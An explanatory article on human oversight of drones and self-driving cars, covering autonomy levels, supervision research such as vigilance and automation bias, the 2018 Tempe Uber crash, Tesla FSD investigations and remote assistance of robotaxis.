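# Human oversight and control of drones and self-driving cars

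## What does it mean for a person to oversee a drone or a self-driving car?

Human oversight of drones and self-driving cars is the work people do to keep these machines within acceptable limits. People decide where and when a machine may operate, watch it while it runs, step in when something goes wrong, and repair or ground it afterwards. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Some drones need a person to control them for the whole flight, while others follow a programmed route and correct for wind and obstacles without human input. A self-driving car does much the same on the road, and its passengers, if any, don't need to know how to drive. The software in both makes many choices in less time than a person would need to check one, so overseeing these machines is a different job from driving or flying them.

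Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law requires it. "Deliberate" means that someone has assigned the overseers to the role and trained them for it, so a passenger who happens to notice a hazard does not count. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers must be able to recognise when action is needed and have the power to bring it about. A robotaxi passenger who sees floodwater ahead cannot stop the car if it has no brake pedal. A remote operator may have a stop button but not know when to press it because the video feed has frozen.

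### Autonomy as a division of tasks

Some engineers describe autonomy as a single quantity, of which a machine has more or less. The best-known scale of this kind, drawn up by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, has ten levels. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. Around the middle, it carries out its own suggestion only if a person approves, and one level higher it gives the person a limited time to object before it goes ahead. At the highest level, it acts without consulting anyone.

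*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that can be automated into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. When a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist, its cameras and other sensors detect a shape, software classifies the shape and predicts its path, a planning program chooses whether to slow down or pass, and the brakes or motor carry out that choice. In principle, a person could perform any one of these functions while the machine performed the other three.

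Two drones can have the same level of automation but leave different tasks to the person overseeing them. Suppose two drones search a flooded valley, and each needs a person's approval before it drops a life jacket. The first operator watches the raw video and looks for survivors herself. The second sees only the images in which the software has detected a person, each with an approval button beside it. Both drones rank the same on a scale of who decides, since both wait for approval. But the only software errors the second operator can catch are false alarms. If the software overlooks somebody on a roof, she can't notice, because the software does the sensing and interpreting.

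The four functions are not always easy to tell apart inside the machine. Some driving software uses a single neural network to turn camera images into steering commands, with no clear point where interpreting ends and deciding begins. The four-function model is still useful for thinking about oversight, because one can ask which of the four jobs a person does, and with what information, however the software is built.

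### The driving levels

The usual vocabulary for road vehicles comes from SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the vehicle industry. Its six levels describe who performs the driving task, the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road. The table follows the short descriptions in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), a September revision that reworded them to make the differences between levels clearer.

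| Level | What the engaged feature does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drive |
| 1 | Supports steering or speed | Supervise continually and intervene when needed |
| 2 | Supports steering and speed | Supervise continually and intervene when needed |
| 3 | Drives under defined conditions | Drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction |
| 4 | Drives under defined conditions | Nothing to keep the risk down |
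| 5 | Drives wherever and whenever a human could | Nothing |

At Levels 1 and 2 the person is still the driver, even when the car is steering. From Level 3 upwards the vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving while engaged. The "defined conditions" of Levels 3 and 4 are the system's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, places, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. For example, a car's ODD might be limited to mapped city streets, below a certain speed, when there is no heavy snow.

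Level 3 and Level 4 differ in whether a person or the system must respond when the system fails or reaches the edge of its ODD. A Level 3 system calls for a takeover, the passing of control from the machine to a person during operation. If the person does not respond, the vehicle may do no more than stop in its lane, according to the previous edition of the standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Without a person's help, a Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for when it cannot safely continue. It must be able to do so even after a complete loss of power.

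A level applies to the feature engaged at the moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one street and Level 0 on the next. The levels also describe the role a person is supposed to perform, whether or not they perform it. SAE International gives the example of a driver who uses adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and stops watching the road. That person is still the driver, but is neglecting the role. "Level 2" therefore describes what the designers expect of the driver, and people are poor at watching a system for long periods when it seldom fails.

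SAE's 2021 edition also lists "autonomous", "self-driving" and "control" as deprecated terms. The first two are too common to avoid, but "control" needs care because it can mean a driver's use of the brake or a company's power to take its whole fleet off the road.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who work with drones more often describe the human role by its place in a loop, the repeating cycle from sensing to action. A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop can watch and veto, and a person out of the loop has no part in the action after starting the system. These positions correspond roughly to steps on the Sheridan and Verplank scale and share its weakness, which is that they describe who decides but not who does the sensing and interpreting.

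The phrases "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" make sense only when applied to a particular action. People may be out of the loop for the motor corrections that keep a delivery drone level, on the loop for its route, and in the loop for its launch. The time available to intervene also matters, because an operator with half a second to object is formally on the loop but in practice out of it. The debate over armed drones is mainly about the use of force against a target the drone itself has selected.

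Three further terms describe ways people can help a vehicle in trouble. A safety driver sits in the vehicle to watch the system and take over when it fails. Developers use safety drivers mostly in testing. In remote assistance, a distant person gives information or advice to a vehicle that keeps driving itself, for example that the lane beyond the traffic cones is open. Remote driving is steering, braking or accelerating a vehicle from a distance. Terms for remote support entered the standard vocabulary fairly late, in a revision described in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). Of the four functions, a remote assistant takes back some of the interpreting and perhaps part of a decision. A remote driver takes back nearly everything but sees the road only through the vehicle's sensors.

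### Control before, during and after operation

These terms all concern oversight while a machine is moving, but people do much of the work of governing it before and after. Before operation, they set limits and decide whether to authorise it. During operation, they watch and intervene. Afterwards, they review what happened and may change the system or withdraw it from use.

Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction within oversight. In their "real-time" layer, people can halt or override a single output before it does harm. In the "systemic" layer, developers study aggregate results and then redesign or retrain the system. The "compliance" layer covers the enforcement of regulations and contracts. The United Nations' rules for automated driving, which UN News (2026) described in June, require a manufacturer, before putting an automated driving system (ADS) on the road, to have an audited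 safety management system and to demonstrate that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. Developers commonly present this demonstration as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting their performance.

A single robotaxi trip involves all three periods. Suppose a passenger in Las Vegas books a ride with Zoox, an Amazon company whose vehicle has four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Years of human decisions precede the booking. US law generally forbids selling or commercially deploying a car that does not meet every federal safety standard, and several standards assume a human driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, therefore had to exempt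 the Zoox vehicle from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility and windshield wiping (NHTSA, 2026). The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and comes with "Operational Authorizations", which the agency can expand as the technology matures. Zoox must also publish maps of where its vehicles operate, and it needs state and local approval before it charges fares (Carrier Management, 2026).

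Once the car is under way, smoke from a burning building drifts across the street. The ADS does the sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Under the arrangements that NHTSA accepted for Zoox's earlier demonstration rides, remote staff called "TeleGuidance tacticians" monitor the trip and can offer assistance, and the passenger can talk to their centre at any time. For the commercial service, all remote operators must be in the United States. The passenger has no steering controls. If neither the software nor the remote advice resolves the situation, the car should reach a minimal risk condition. That may well be the safest outcome for the passenger, but it is less obviously so for a fire crew whose path is blocked by a stationary robotaxi. In July, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about a clear pattern of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency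 services.

After the trip, Zoox must report any crash or inappropriate stop, and NHTSA can tighten the conditions or revoke the exemption. In one real case, following Morrison's letter, Zoox recalled its entire fleet of 105 vehicles for a software update because they might not detect heavy smoke, Carrier Management reports. No remote assistant could have made that change during a ride. The update also applied to every car at once, so a review after one trip set limits for the next.

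Oversight of a delivery-drone flight follows the same order, but more of it happens before the flight. Details vary by country and company, but typically an aviation authority approves the operator and the area of flight. The operator's staff then set the route, the maximum height, the strongest wind the drone may fly in and the places it must avoid. During the flight the drone steers itself while a remote pilot follows its position on a screen and can order it to hold, turn back or land. Near the customer's garden, the drone's sensors check for people and obstacles before it lowers the parcel. Afterwards the operator keeps the flight records and reports accidents, and the authority can suspend the operator's permission to fly.

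Overseeing a drone is difficult when it loses the radio connection to its operator, a failure called lost link. A car that loses its connection can usually pull over, but a drone uses energy even to hover, and landing could injure someone below. The operator therefore has to decide before take-off whether a drone with a lost link will continue, return or land, and where. This is real human control, exercised in advance. A written lost-link procedure is a small example of an explicit norm, a rule for who decides what, under which conditions, and what happens if nobody decides.

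### Robotaxis without pedals

By late 2026, Level 4 driving was an ordinary commercial service in several American cities. The largest US operator, Alphabet's Waymo, had about 4,000 vehicles in October and planned to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), with an intermediate target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). These cars remain within an operational design domain (ODD), which the company widens in stages. In one week, for example, it extended coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

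The number of driverless rides affects what kind of oversight is possible. Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September alone, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Reviewing each ride for one minute would take some 850 hours of work a day. A company could perhaps afford that, but the review would come after the ride. Hubbard also notes that nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state are driven without a passenger, so much of the time there is not even an untrained person on board to notice a problem.

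Zoox is far smaller, but its vehicle's design is important. Its exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) explains that the vehicle has no brake pedal because no human driver is meant to operate it. An occupant cannot take over, and a conventional safety driver would have no manual controls to use. Zoox has told the regulator that its vehicles stay "in our direct control at all times", since it owns the fleet and does not sell them. As the owner, it can quickly ground or update every car, but nobody can brake one by hand.

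The approval also exposed a gap in the rules, as no federal standard yet measures how well an ADS drives. NHTSA found the vehicle as safe as an equivalent one that meets the waived standards, but those standards cover equipment. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) highlights the agency's acknowledgement that its authority over automated driving is limited. Morrison expects the first federal standards for automated driving before the end of the Trump administration.

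The agency is also moving to make pedal-free cars routine. A pending proposal, which NHTSA (2026) published on 26 June and later opened to a further 30 days of comment, would change the braking standard so that cars no human will ever drive would not need a hand or foot brake. They would still have to stop within the same distances, and cars with manual controls would keep all existing requirements. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, the agency expects that this and its other revisions may make individual exemptions unnecessary. The published maps, the US-based remote operators and the expandable authorisations are all conditions of Zoox's exemption, so a car that needs no exemption would not be subject to them unless regulators wrote them into another rule. NHTSA could still investigate defects and oversee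 recalls, but it mostly uses those powers once vehicles are already on the road.

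## Why does oversight get harder as the machine gets better?

As a machine becomes more reliable, its supervisor has less to do and gets less practice at the work that remains. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She describes designers who consider people unreliable and automate as much of their work as they can. The operator is left to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, and to monitor the rest.

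The tasks left to people tend to be rare and difficult, and people lose the skills for them. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few well-timed adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct. Such skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching a screen may take over like a novice when something has already gone wrong. People also need time to understand the current situation. A driver taking over from a car may have seconds, whereas Bainbridge mentions plant operators who came into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

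Companies often install a computer because it can weigh more information than a person, and do it faster, which also makes its decisions hard for a person to check. A supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and that can be misleading. An automatic controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until it can no longer compensate. For example, if a car's software steers against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre, the car keeps straight and the driver notices nothing.

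Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies of industry. Unlike plant operators, most motorists still drive by hand part of the time, though that may change. Bainbridge pointed out that the first supervisors of automated plants had once run them manually, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Supervisors get less practice at stepping in as the machine becomes more reliable. If a machine develops a fault that needs human help once per 1,000 hours, a supervisor on eight-hour shifts will handle one about every 125 shifts, or roughly twice in a working year. If engineers make the machine ten times more reliable, the gap grows to 1,250 shifts, or about five years.

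A better machine can still be safer, even if its supervisors miss a larger share of its faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that supervisors miss one fault in ten when faults come every 100 hours, and half of them when faults come every 1,000 hours. The average number of missed faults per 1,000 hours falls from one with the old machine to half of one with the new. The new machine is therefore twice as safe, although it has only a tenth as many faults. A company that expected its supervisors to keep catching nine faults in ten would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of five.

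### Vigilance, automation bias and situation awareness

Supervisors can fail in three ways that the word "inattention" doesn't distinguish, and psychologists have studied each separately. Some supervisors stop noticing signals. Others have evidence in front of them that the machine is wrong but go along with it anyway. And a person who has just looked up may not yet know what is around the car.

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s, after concerns that British radar operators were missing submarines. His observers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, one per second. About two dozen times an hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps at once, and the observers had to report each jump. They missed about 16 per cent of the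 jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, after which their performance roughly levelled off.

Bainbridge concluded from this research that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. Mackworth's results are less dramatic, since his observers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end. But his task gave them frequent signals to detect. His pointer would have made about 24,000 double jumps in the 1,000 hours that the machine in the example above takes to produce one fault.

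Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it can affect even people who are alert and busy. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored a set of gauges as part of a simulated flight task, and some had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended actions. The experimenters told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, while students without an aid missed the same events only 3 per cent of the time. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. The participants were not pilots and no lives were at stake, which may have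 made them careless. Still, the result suggests that showing people more information may not be enough to prevent automation bias.

Situation awareness means knowing what is nearby, what it is doing and what it will probably do next. Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter tested how quickly people acquire it in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017). They showed 34 participants animated clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a bird's-eye view of the road and estimated their relative speeds. They stopped getting better at placing the cars after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants only had to watch the road, while a driver who looks up from a phone has to form the same picture while also steering.

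### How long a takeover takes

A car moving at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 90 metres during a three-second takeover. If the driver then brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about another 64 metres to stop.

Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). The studies' average take-over times ranged from less than one second to nearly twenty, with a mean of about 2.7 seconds. People were slower when they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and faster when the warning included a sound or vibration. They were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, which suggests that ordinary drivers, who may not have had to take over for months, would be slower than the laboratory averages.

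Urgency also shortened takeover times, so a short time partly reflects the driver's hurry and is a poor measure of how well they then drove. *Transition to manual* (2014), a driving-simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after regaining control. At 30 metres per second, they would travel more than a kilometre in that time. A takeover time measured only to the first touch of the wheel leaves out this period.

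All these experiments include a warning, or at least a clear moment when the person has to act. Drivers at Level 2, and safety drivers testing unfinished systems, often have to notice the problem without any prompt.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own automated driving system (ADS) engaged and a safety driver behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table draws on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

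| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What the car and safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, outside the car's path (radar) | Car at 44 mph (71 km/h); driver had begun looking down at about 6.0 |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary (lidar) | No change |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | No change |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | No change |
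| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | No change |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Software held back braking for one second; driver looked up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Alert sounded and software began a gradual slowdown |
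| 0.02 | No further change | Driver turned the wheel; car at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The sensors had detected the woman in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It also treated unknown objects as stationary and was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It therefore kept losing the evidence that she was walking towards the car's lane.

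When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The safety driver was supposed to handle real emergencies during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began. The software also could not use the car's full braking force. If the force it was allowed to use could not prevent a collision, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

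The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she looked down towards where she had put the phone 34 percent of the time. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

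Uber had removed safeguards that might have compensated for a distracted driver. It switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second employee from its test cars, which let it run more of them. That employee had taken notes and helped watch the road. The remaining person had to watch the road alone and occasionally enter notes on a tablet.

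The car also had an inward-facing camera, but supervisors seldom reviewed the video. Even with so few checks, the company had caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule in the preceding year. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had looked at footage of the woman driving in Tempe. She had by then completed the route 73 times with the ADS engaged.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the ADS, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers contributed. Prosecutors charged only the driver. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that seldom fails, and cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when the failures are rare. Complacency only partly explains what she did,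 because she set a show playing before the drive and so, unlike Mackworth's observers, had decided not to watch the road. It may well explain why that decision seemed safe after 73 uneventful trips. Either way, Uber had already caught 18 drivers with their phones, so it had good reason to expect another.

Uber later showed that the missing protections were feasible. By December 2018, it had changed its radar frequencies so that the Volvo braking could stay on, put a second person back in the car, and removed the one-second pause. Its revised software also kept an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, that software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

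### Tesla's supervised systems

The driver in Tempe was a paid employee with three weeks of training. Tesla gives a similar job to its customers. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, works on city streets, but it is a Level 2 feature, so the owner is still the driver.

The most relevant US investigation concerns how FSD handles poor visibility. Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. The company added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and to warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which that software may have failed. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference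 in three of the nine.

In March the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of a defect investigation, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), raises the possibility that the drivers did not know FSD was performing poorly or that they needed to intervene. If so, the case differs from Tempe, because a driver can watch the road carefully and still not know that the cameras no longer detect the car ahead.

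The fatal crash in Rimrock, Arizona, shows another weakness of using a person as the backup. A Tesla with FSD engaged struck a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her car after an earlier collision. CBT News reports that the Tesla's driver was struggling with sun glare. Glare can blind a camera and a person at the same moment, so engineers who multiply the two failure rates as though they were independent will greatly underestimate the chance that both will fail on a drive into a setting sun.

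In October 2025, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened a separate investigation into traffic violations, including running red lights. The investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles. By December the agency had counted at least 80 incidents, 62 of them from drivers' complaints, according to EVMagz. Those drivers evidently noticed what the car had done, but we can't tell from a complaint whether they noticed in time to stop it.

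None of these counts gives a crash rate. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, has cautioned against concluding from the number of reports that Tesla's system is worse than its rivals', because Tesla is much better at reporting crashes (Fortune, 2026). First accounts of a crash can also mislead. In June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house near Houston and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had been using the automated feature, and NHTSA opened a special investigation, its 46th in a decade involving Teslas with such technology (Condon, *Top auto regulator opens special probe*, 2026). In July, federal investigators said that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026), overriding FSD (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving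 system in fatal crash*, 2026). Supervised driving depends on drivers being able to override the software, and they can do so even when they are the ones making the mistake.

### Can monitoring and alerts restore attention?

Carmakers can reply that even if people can't watch a reliable machine for long, the machine can monitor their attention and alert them when it drifts or when the machine needs help. Bainbridge herself recommended alarms for rare events that someone must notice quickly.

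Alerts do get people to act. About 19 minutes before the crash in Tempe, the ADS sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the same safety driver took control three seconds later. But the software has to detect a problem early enough for an alert to help. The NTSB estimated that full braking had to begin about two seconds before impact to stop the car in time. Allowing three seconds for the takeover, the driver would have needed an alert about five seconds before impact, when the software classified the woman as a stationary object outside the car's path. A louder or better-designed alert would have made no difference, because the software had not detected a problem that would trigger one. The Tesla visibility crashes look similar, except that the warning system itself failed, which is the problem Bainbridge had raised by asking who would notice when an alarm stopped working.

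Monitoring the driver avoids that difficulty because it doesn't require the software to detect that it is about to fail, but it does change how drivers behave. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, reported in 2024 on 14 people who each drove a Tesla for about a month. They covered some 12,000 miles using Autopilot, an older Level 2 feature, and set off 3,858 reminders to pay attention. The car measured attention by checking for slight movements of the steering wheel. After the first week, warnings that escalated beyond the initial reminder fell by 64 per cent, because people had learned to respond promptly. But they also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away or doing something else.

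A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is a stricter check on attention. Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads, uses one. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes in which Fords with BlueCruise engaged hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, and found that overreliance on the automation had contributed. In the crash that killed two people, a car ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. The NTSB found no record that either the driver or the system braked or steered before impact, even though the car had eye tracking. The NTSB (2026) listed limitations of the driver monitoring among the safety issues, but also alcohol-impaired driving, so the crashes do not clearly show how well monitoring works for a sober driver.

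Two crashes are too few to show how many others the cameras prevented. Researchers would need to compare crash rates per mile between cars with stricter and looser monitoring, but the United States does not collect the data. The NTSB complained that no federal rule requires cars with partial automation to record the necessary information, and that manufacturers do not always know when their systems have been involved in a crash. There is also no clear federal standard for the systems, so each company decides how long a driver may look away and can change that limit. In late 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that an FSD update allowed texting in some situations, according to EVMagz.

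On the evidence so far, monitoring is worth having, and it would probably have caught the driver in Tempe, who looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. It can get a driver to look back at the road, but it can't shorten the time the driver then needs to understand the traffic. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response rather than a more attentive operator. She wrote that if nobody can build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

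## What can a distant person do for a driverless car?

A driverless car has no safety driver to take the wheel, so the companies that run these cars keep staff in operations centres, sometimes on another continent. The software sends them a request when it needs help. This avoids part of the vigilance problem, because the staff don't have to watch a quiet screen for a rare fault. But the software sends no request if it doesn't detect a problem, which is also why an alert would not have helped in Tempe.

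Much of what the public knows about this work comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts. In February the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) wrote to seven companies, complaining that they had disclosed little about how often their staff step in or whether those staff can take full control of a car. Markey published the replies as one document, which begins with Gerardo Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), written for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. The other six replies came from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

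### A request for help, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that comes to roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern and the software can't determine which lane they close. The software sends that question to an operations centre. Waymo told Markey that the software may send a question even when it could confidently go on without an answer. A dead traffic light can also trigger a request, and The Spokesman-Review reported that the cars sent a "concentrated spike" of requests during a blackout in San Francisco.

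Waymo's system assigns the question to an available agent who is certified for that type of request. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras beside a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. A Waymo agent is better placed than the drone operator who sees only the images her software has picked out, because the agent can, at least in principle, notice something in the video that the software didn't detect.

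The agent may only need to answer the car's question. For harder problems, the agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path around the obstacle. Motional's car stops before sending a plan with its request, and the agent approves the plan or suggests another. May Mobility's agents can approve a manoeuvre that the company has not cleared in advance.

While the agent is thinking, the ADS keeps control of the car and continues to use its own sensors. According to Waymo, the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies. When an answer arrives, the software checks it against the current situation and may follow the advice, delay acting on it or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, the car waits before taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. After replying, the agent returns to a pool and takes the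 next request, probably from a different car. If advice can't free the car, Waymo sends a roadside crew to drive it away.

Remote help depends on the software recognising when to ask for it and when to wait. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for decades, describes a case where it did not in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. A Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and sent a crash alert to its operations centre. It then began to pull over without waiting for a reply, and dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath. Waymo's cars also pull over after a detected collision whether or not a remote agent has confirmed it, so they rely on the software to recognise when moving would be dangerous.

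### Remote driving

Tesla was the only one of the seven companies to tell Markey that its staff may drive a car from a distance. Tesla's letter describes this as a last resort. A remote operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and the car then limits the operator to 10 mph (16 km/h). The software checks the connection's quality before it accepts any commands.

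Tesla allows this so that someone can move a badly placed car without waiting for a police officer or a Tesla employee to reach it. That might have been useful during a shooting in Austin, when a police officer had to move a Waymo car manually. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that the officer took about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly a minute more, in contact with Waymo, to disengage the ADS and drive to a parking garage. Waymo's agents could talk the officer through it but couldn't drive the car themselves.

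Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering held at a fixed angle. As of February, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

Tesla has used its own remote-driving system, and at least three of its cars have crashed under remote control. In July 2025, after a car in Tesla's robotaxi service failed to move forward, a remote operator drove it over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph (13 km/h). In January 2026, another operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph (14 km/h). In both cases, a Tesla employee inside the car had asked for help. Electrek (2026) reported a third crash, in Houston, the first that Tesla had listed in federal crash data as having a remote driver. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress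 of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that other Tesla robotaxi crashes involved no remote operator. A 10 mph limit makes collisions much less violent, but evidently doesn't prevent remote operators from hitting stationary objects.

### How far a car moves during the delay

Video takes time to reach the agent, and the agent's reply takes time to reach the car. This delay is called latency. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. The other figures in the table come from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which summarises the inquiry. The distances are speed multiplied by time.

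| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 10 mph (16 km/h) | Distance at 35 mph (56 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, typical | 100–140 ms | 0.4–0.6 m | 1.6–2.2 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 2.2 m | 7.8 m |
| Waymo, US centres, median | 150 ms | 0.7 m | 2.3 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad, median | 250 ms | 1.1 m | 3.9 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 0.9 m | 3.1 m |
| Motional, car to agent | 300 ms | 1.3 m | 4.7 m |
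| Motional, agent to car | 80 ms | 0.4 m | 1.3 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 1.5 m | 5.2 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The omission matters more for Tesla, because a remote driver faces the delay in both directions. Waymo's staff abroad don't drive, but suppose someone with their connection were driving a car at 35 mph. A child who ran into the road would appear on the screen a quarter of a second late. If the driver took a second to react and the command took another quarter of a second to arrive, the car would travel about 23 metres before it began to brake. With a driver inside who reacted just as fast, it would travel about 16. At 10 mph the remotely driven car would travel less than 7 metres, so Tesla's speed limit makes the delay much more tolerable.

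A car that has stopped to ask a question doesn't move while it waits, however long the delay. The road around it can still change, but most of the wait is the time the agent needs to think. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds". If it were five seconds, a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second would cover 25 metres before the answer arrived. Using a centre abroad would add about 0.2 seconds for the round trip, or one more metre. In either case, the software has to check the road again before the car moves, and a slightly faster network would make little difference.

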